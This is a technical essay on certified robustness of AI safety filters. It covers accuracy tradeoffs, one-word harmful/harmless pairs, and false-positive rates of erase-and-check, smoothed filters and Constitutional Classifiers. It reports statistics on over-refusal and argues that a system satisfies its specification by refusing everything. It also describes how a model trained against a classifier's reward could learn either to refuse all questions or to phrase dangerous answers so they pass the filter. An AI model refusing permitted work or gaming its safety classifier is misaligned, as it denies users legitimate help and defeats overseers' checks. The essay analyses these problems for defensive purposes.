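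These gaps understate the loss of accuracy, because aiming for a larger radius also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. That accuracy falls by 16 points for Hu and colleagues between radius 0.14 and radius 1, and by 11 points for the smoothed classifier between radius 1 and radius 2. *VanillaBench* (2026) covers robust networks in general and adds ordinary networks for comparison to the usual leaderboard, which lists only robust ones. It finds that the most recent robust networks come closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones did, but the difference is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

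### When the true label changes inside the ball

Besides reducing accuracy on unaltered inputs, as described above, too much robustness can cause errors on altered ones. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study changes that alter an input's true label but not the label the classifier gives it. For an input x, ε* is the size of the smallest change that moves it into another class. If a classifier labels x correctly and has a certified radius larger than ε*, the certificate proves that the classifier mislabels the changed input, and a larger radius guarantees more such errors.

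Distant pedestrians show how easily this can happen. Suppose a pedestrian covers 40 pixels of a camera image, and each of the 120 colour values differs from the road behind by 0.1. Painting the pedestrian over with road is a change of l2 size

0.1 × √120 ≈ 1.10

The street scene used to illustrate smoothing had a certified radius of 1.16. If the classifier labels the empty road "clear" with that radius, it provably still outputs "clear" when the pedestrian appears.

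Replacing a larger object in an image requires a larger change. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph with a change of l2 size 19, far larger than current methods can certify. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible, so no l2 radius can separate the changes a classifier should ignore from those it should notice.

They tested the problem on MNIST, where researchers had reached much larger radii relative to the images. For each of 100 digits, a program found a nearly aligned training image of a different digit, then moved the original towards that image within an l-infinity limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered images. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 21% of the program's images at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, and for 88% of the handmade images at 0.4.

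These results also weaken the argument from separation. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training images from different classes were 0.737 apart, which suggests that perturbations of up to about 0.37 shouldn't change the correct label. Yet at 0.3, people already saw a different digit in a fifth of the images. The datasets look separated partly because they leave out the images in between.

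One of the networks tested had a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was valid, and the assumption that the true label stays constant was false. An ordinary network without any defence did better than five robust ones on the images whose label people had changed at 0.4, agreeing with people on 51% compared with 8% to 27%. (Three of the five had made no claim of robustness to changes of that kind and size.)

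Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can learn to ignore changes that people notice, and still do well on the test set, because curated datasets contain features that are robust and predictive but irrelevant. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, but it would help little with an 8 written with a thinner pen. The horse classifier that relied on blue sky had a similar fault. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought robust networks closer to people's labels, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

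The problem would disappear with a distance measure that always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image by comparing it with labeled examples. Xie and colleagues make nearly the same point about writing a formula for a stop sign. Choosing a threat model that never includes a change of label requires knowledge that the specification lacks.

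### "Kill a process" and "kill a person"

Researchers can choose a radius for images that is small enough that the true label rarely changes, but even the smallest possible radius may be too large for prompts. For example, replacing one word turns "How do I kill a process?", an everyday question about computers, into "How do I kill a person?", which changes the true label.

As with the bomb and the shed, a certificate for one replaced word at the harmful prompt proves that the filter also blocks the harmless question about processes. If the filter instead labels that question "safe" with a certificate of the same size, it provably lets the harmful prompt through. No filter can have both certificates, and either one guarantees an error. The two classes are one edit apart, so r in Yang and colleagues' theorem is at most one half, and the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness to even a single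 edit.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes a general tradeoff in which a model that is less sensitive to variations in its input captures fewer of the fine distinctions that accuracy depends on. Changing "process" to "person", for example, is a small edit that greatly changes the meaning.

A harm classifier should ignore some edits and react to others. Here are some changes to the harmful question:

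| Edit | Example | Should the label stay "harmful"? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | How do I k1ll a person | Yes |
| Added nonsense | How do I kill a person lamp seven oblique | Yes |
| Replaced minor word | How can I kill a person | Yes |
| Full rewording | Ways to end someone's life | Yes |
| Replaced object | How do I kill a process | No |
| Added context | How do I kill a person in this video game | Probably not |

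Neither the number of edited words nor the type of edit predicts the last column well, since "can" for "do" and "process" for "person" are both single replacements. A threat model that allowed only the first replacement would need a list, for each prompt, of the words that make it harmful, and anyone who could write all those lists would already have much of the specification.

Ignoring added text is safer than ignoring replaced text, but only if the addition is nonsense, because added context can make a request harmless, as in the video game example here or the bomb shelter request that erase-and-check blocks. A developer could certify robustness only to suffixes that look like gibberish, but would then need another classifier to recognize gibberish, and the certificate would not cover the fluent suffixes that attackers can also write.

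Developers can train and test a filter on pairs of similar texts that should get different labels. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 project by Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to change the meaning of a document with as few edits as possible. Doing the same for harm would produce pairs such as the two questions above, and a filter would have to label both correctly. This would expose a filter that achieves robustness by treating the word "kill" as harmful everywhere. The test would cover only the pairs that people wrote.

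### Whether the case against a tradeoff applies to harm

Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification don't fundamentally conflict. They assume that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label stays constant within ε of every natural input. They say a tradeoff is unavoidable if the first assumption fails. Both assumptions are plausible for recognizing dogs despite faint noise, but doubtful for detecting harmful prompts.

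If distance means the number of edits, the one-word examples contradict the first premise. Harmful and safe prompts may well be further apart in meaning, and a language model's activations capture some of that difference. But to separate the two classes, a measure of meaning would have to place "kill a process" far from "kill a person" and close to every other harmless question about computers. Tramèr and colleagues' result implies that doing this correctly for every prompt is as hard as the original problem.

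The second premise assumes that each prompt has a true label. Mangal and colleagues object that in the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed, identical or nearly identical inputs can have different labels. They argue that an adversarial example should cause an error, not a switch between equally valid labels. This objection is fair for photographs of animals, but identical inputs with different labels are normal in harm classification, because a nurse and a poisoner can ask about the lethal dose of a drug in the same words.

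People also disagree about prompts when they know the context. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on a tenth of all prompts and are unanimous on the rest. Using only the meaning of the prompts, a classifier can agree with a randomly chosen annotator at most 96% of the time. If a filter scored 98% on a large test set labelled this way, it would have to be using hints about who had labelled each prompt, such as the style of a particular source dataset. Like the weak features in the theorem, these hints would raise measured accuracy, and an attacker could imitate them.

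An operator can settle the disagreement by writing a policy and training the classifier on labels that follow it. This gives each prompt a definite label, but it doesn't separate the classes. If the policy permits general questions about how a poison works and forbids practical ones, many prompts will be close to the boundary, and small changes in wording will move some of them across it.

The operator could also add a third label for disputed prompts, as GloRo does for images near the boundary. The filter would then need robustness only for clearly harmful and clearly safe prompts, which may more often be several edits apart. But "kill a process" and "kill a person" are one edit apart, and the third label wouldn't help there because nobody disputes how to label either prompt. An optimizer that can't get a harmful prompt labelled "safe" might also still get it labelled "disputed", so the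 operator would have to block disputed prompts or send them to a person.

These theorems concern accuracy, which counts both kinds of error, but a prompt filter's one-sided certificate protects only the label "harmful". A filter could therefore catch every harmful prompt under every change without contradicting the theorems, but all the errors caused by that robustness would be safe prompts flagged as harmful.

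## False positives in certified safety filters

Certificates for prompt filters protect only the label "harmful", and the methods that produce them tend to make a filter block more safe prompts. Erase-and-check runs many checks on a prompt and blocks it if any one of them flags it. Smoothed filters need low thresholds, and their random changes to a prompt can hide the words that show it is safe.

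### One flag among many checks

A safe prompt gets past erase-and-check only if the base classifier passes every text that the procedure checks. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags each of these texts with probability q, and its errors are independent. With m checks,

probability of blocking a safe prompt = 1 − (1 − q)^m

For a safe prompt of 50 tokens and a q of 0.1%, which would be excellent for a harm classifier, this gives:

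| Mode | Most tokens erased | Checks | Safe prompts blocked | q that would keep this at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 20 | 21 | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Insertion | 20 | 811 | 56% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Infusion | 3 | 20,876 | all but one in a billion | 1 in a million |

Longer prompts do worse in the last two modes. At 100 tokens, insertion mode needs 1,811 checks and blocks 84% of safe prompts.

Measured false positive rates are far lower than they would be if errors were independent. Kumar and colleagues tested a DistilBERT version of the filter in infusion mode, with up to six tokens erased, and it passed 119 of 120 safe prompts. A typical 14-token prompt needs 6,476 checks in that mode. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging the prompt, the filter would have blocked more than 99% of such prompts.

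The classifier's errors are not independent, because the checked texts overlap. A classifier that passes "Describe the life and contributions of Marie Curie" will nearly always pass it without "the" too. If the errors always coincided, the procedure would block 0.1% of safe prompts however many checks it ran.

Training on shortened safe prompts also helped. For the infusion classifier, Kumar and colleagues erased at most three tokens from these training prompts, but the benefit held in tests with six tokens erased. More checks can still reduce accuracy. In a small test on 30 safe prompts, accuracy fell much faster when the procedure had to cover two inserted blocks instead of one.

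The test prompts were also easy. Mia and colleagues found that erase-and-check can do much worse on safe prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

Some false positives are certain to occur regardless of the classifier's error rate, as with the bomb shelter question in suffix mode. Insertion mode adds more. For example, it blocks the harmless question "How do I make a bath bomb" because erasing "bath" leaves a harmful request.

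### Low thresholds and hidden words

A smoothed filter averages the base classifier's outputs over many altered copies of the input, so a single wrong flag has little effect if the threshold is high. But the threshold can't be higher than the lowest average an attacker could cause. When the noise hides each token with probability 0.1, the masking bound for two replaced tokens is at most 0.1², or 1%, even for a perfect classifier.

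Chen and colleagues used a much lower threshold, 0.000046. Suppose the base classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the altered copies of every safe prompt. The average score of a safe prompt is then 0.001, about 22 times the threshold, and the filter blocks every safe prompt. (Lowering a threshold has a similar effect without smoothing, as Kezins and colleagues' strict threshold for BERT showed.)

The noise also makes errors more likely. At the same masking rate, 8.1% of the copies of the bath bomb question hide "bath" but still show "make" and "bomb". If the classifier flags those copies, the average score is at least 0.081, more than 1,700 times the threshold.

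A better classifier can't solve this, because "How do I make a pipe bomb" produces the same masked text. Whichever label the classifier gives that text, it is wrong for one of the two questions. Fine-tuning on masked prompts, as Cheng and colleagues do, has the same limit. They give each masked prompt the label of its full prompt, so identical masked prompts can have opposite labels, and the model can learn at most how often each label occurs for that text.

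Cheng and colleagues report 94.1% utility on benign inputs for their fine-tuned model, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. Fine-tuning helps with ordinary requests, but averaging over them can hide a high false-positive rate on questions like the one about bath bombs.

### False positives among a million prompts

Most people who use a chatbot have no harmful purpose, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose a filter receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. With the 92% certified detection rate and 3% false-positive rate of the Llama 2 version of erase-and-check in suffix mode, it flags

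1,000 × 0.92 = 920 harmful prompts

999,000 × 0.03 = 29,970 safe prompts

Only about 3% of the 30,890 flags are correct. Human reviewers would need about 515 hours to check them all at one minute each. If only 10 prompts in the million were harmful, which may be more realistic for requests about weapons of mass destruction, about 9 of the roughly 30,000 flags would be correct.

Catching all 1,000 harmful prompts would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct, because it would add only 80 correct flags. Halving the false-positive rate would remove almost 15,000 wrong ones. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the flags to be correct.

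In this example, the filter blocks about 33 safe prompts for every harmful one it catches. That may be acceptable if the harmful prompt asks how to make a nerve agent, but not if it asks for an insulting joke. The operator has to make this judgement because the certificate does not measure how much worse one type of error is than the other.

### Deployed filters without a certificate

Developers of filters for everyday use can first set a limit on false positives, then catch as much harm as that limit allows. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic did this. The method uses a "constitution" that lists forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as the properties of household chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and responses for each topic, and Anthropic trains one classifier on the prompts and another on the responses.

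Including examples of permitted topics also improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold, and so catch more harm, without exceeding the limit on false positives.

Anthropic first limited how often the system could refuse harmless prompts, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Compared with the unguarded model, the system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more harmless multi-turn conversations and at most 5 points more of the prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts written to provoke refusals. It could refuse no more than 5% of harmless single questions. With a certified filter, the certificate restricts the threshold first, and the operator then finds out how many safe prompts the filter blocks.

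An early version without such limits refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Human attackers spent thousands of hours on this version without finding a universal jailbreak, but because it refused so much, their failure is weak evidence about a filter that people could use. The later version covered only chemical weapons and was tested mainly with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone.

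That later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested, and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. A classifier built the same way, but also covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

The risk of a false positive also accumulates with the response classifier, which scores the response after every token and stops it the first time the score exceeds the threshold. A 600-token response, about the average length in Anthropic's sample, therefore gives the classifier 600 chances to raise a false positive.

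In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that reduces this problem. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activations as Claude generates the response. They average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't stop a harmless response, and their training loss heavily penalizes confident flags on harmless text.

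When the probe flags a conversation, a larger classifier checks it, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the final decision. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, but the system as a whole flagged only 0.05% for refusal. The probe's threshold has to be low because harmful conversations it misses get no second check.

An operator could use such a two-stage system as the base classifier in erase-and-check, since the theorem holds for any base classifier. This should reduce false positives on each check, but the certified detection rate would count only the plain harmful prompts that both stages flag.

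Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Share of traffic refused | Compute relative to the first design | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% | 8.8 |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% | 5.1 |

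The saving in compute is impressive, but the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, which the paper emphasizes, is less impressive. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement probably comes from changes in training and calibration.

The security figures are also uncertain. The final design's figure of 5.1 comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so its lead over the third design, which had five in 569,000, could easily be due to chance. Experts outside the official test programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

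The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so at most 500 safe conversations in a million would be refused, compared with 29,970 safe prompts in the erase-and-check example. Anthropic's classifiers look only for help with weapons of mass destruction, whereas Llama 2 was asked to detect harm in general. Still, a factor of 60 is large enough to explain why an operator might prefer extensive testing to a proof that covers only added tokens.

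### Harmless prompts about sensitive subjects

A filter can have a low false positive rate overall but a high one for a particular group of users. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations, the 2025 classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model would have answered without them. If one conversation in 100 were about chemistry, these refusals would add 0.034 percentage points to the overall rate.

The false-positive rate also depends on how advanced the chemistry is. It was 1.50% on questions from MMLU, a general exam, but 26.05% on questions from GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Anthropic found that larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, so some of the errors come from the classifier's limited competence in chemistry.

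Safety filters may also have refused legitimate queries from biologists. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology queries than other models did, and attributed the higher rate to its constitutional classifiers. The queries came from scenarios chosen because models disagreed about them, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

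Ordinary tests of usefulness can miss false positives. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, that add protective text to a prompt. With either one, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, refusals rose from 12.22% without a defence to 20.56% with Self-Reminder and 28.33% with RPO. With the paper's own method, which combines scores for the prompt and the response, they rose only to 15.56%.

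Other filters show smaller differences. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, blocked 11 of 805 ordinary instructions (1.37%) and 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.20%), a gap that could be due to chance. Two competing filters blocked at most two prompts in either set, which the paper attributes to more permissive rules. These filters also stopped fewer attacks.

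Fixed test sets contain only the false positives that somebody thought of. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) instead generates harmless prompts tailored to each model's weaknesses, some with words such as "kill" or "drug", and has collected 450,000 of them. This is the reverse of a jailbreak attack, since it searches for safe prompts that a model refuses. However, the test doesn't measure justified refusals, so a model that answered everything, including harmful requests, would get a perfect score.

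### Satisfying a specification by refusing everything

Tests that use only harmful prompts have the opposite fault, because they reward a model that refuses everything. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found this fault in an automated judge that was supposed to detect successful jailbreaks but in effect detected whether the model had answered. On harmful prompts, the jailbreak success rate the judge reported was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate for all four models tested. On plain harmless prompts, which contained no attack, it still reported a jailbreak 61% to 70% of the time.

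Specifications can have the same fault. A learned specification must label a reachable input "safe" only if it is truly safe. A classifier that labels everything "harmful" meets this requirement because it never labels anything "safe". As the base classifier in erase-and-check, it would have a certified detection rate of 100% in every mode.

A useful classifier doesn't prevent this either, because the system under test can satisfy the specification by doing nothing. A chatbot that refuses every request never produces a harmful answer. In the driving case, the car must brake whenever g reports a pedestrian, and a car that always brakes satisfies this for every g. An idle system also meets Ammann's example specification, which limits harm relative to doing nothing.

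Doing nothing can be unsafe. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash, and a chatbot that won't say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may leave someone to mix them unknowingly. A specification that counts only harmful answers would miss both kinds of harm.

False positives have a larger effect when the classifier's label becomes a training reward. Suppose a model earns 1 for an answer that the classifier approves, 0 for a refusal and −c for an answer that it flags. If the classifier flags 26% of good answers to advanced chemistry questions, the average reward for answering is

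0.74 − 0.26c

This is negative once c exceeds about 2.8. With c = 3, a model that couldn't predict which answers the classifier would flag would do best to refuse every such question, so a 26% false-positive rate would lead to a 100% refusal rate.

If the model can predict what the classifier will flag, it may learn to phrase its answers so that they pass. That is harmless for a good answer about chemistry, but the same phrasing might also get a dangerous answer past the filter.

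The obvious remedy is to require the system to be useful as well. For instance, the specification could require the chatbot to answer every prompt labelled "safe" and the car to keep moving whenever g classifies the road as clear. Refusing every prompt or always braking would then violate the specification.

This remedy makes false negatives more dangerous. Under the original requirement, a car could still brake for a pedestrian whom g had missed, because the requirement applied only when g detected one. Under the extra requirement, the car would have to drive on, and a verifier would reject any car that braked. Likewise, the chatbot would have to answer every harmful prompt that the filter had mislabelled, even if it would have refused on its own.

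Developers can avoid this by requiring the system to be useful only on average, for example by answering 99% of the safe prompts in a test set. The system can then still refuse a harmful prompt that the filter missed. But the unanswered 1% could include every question in the test set about advanced chemistry, so developers also need separate limits for the subjects where false positives are most common.
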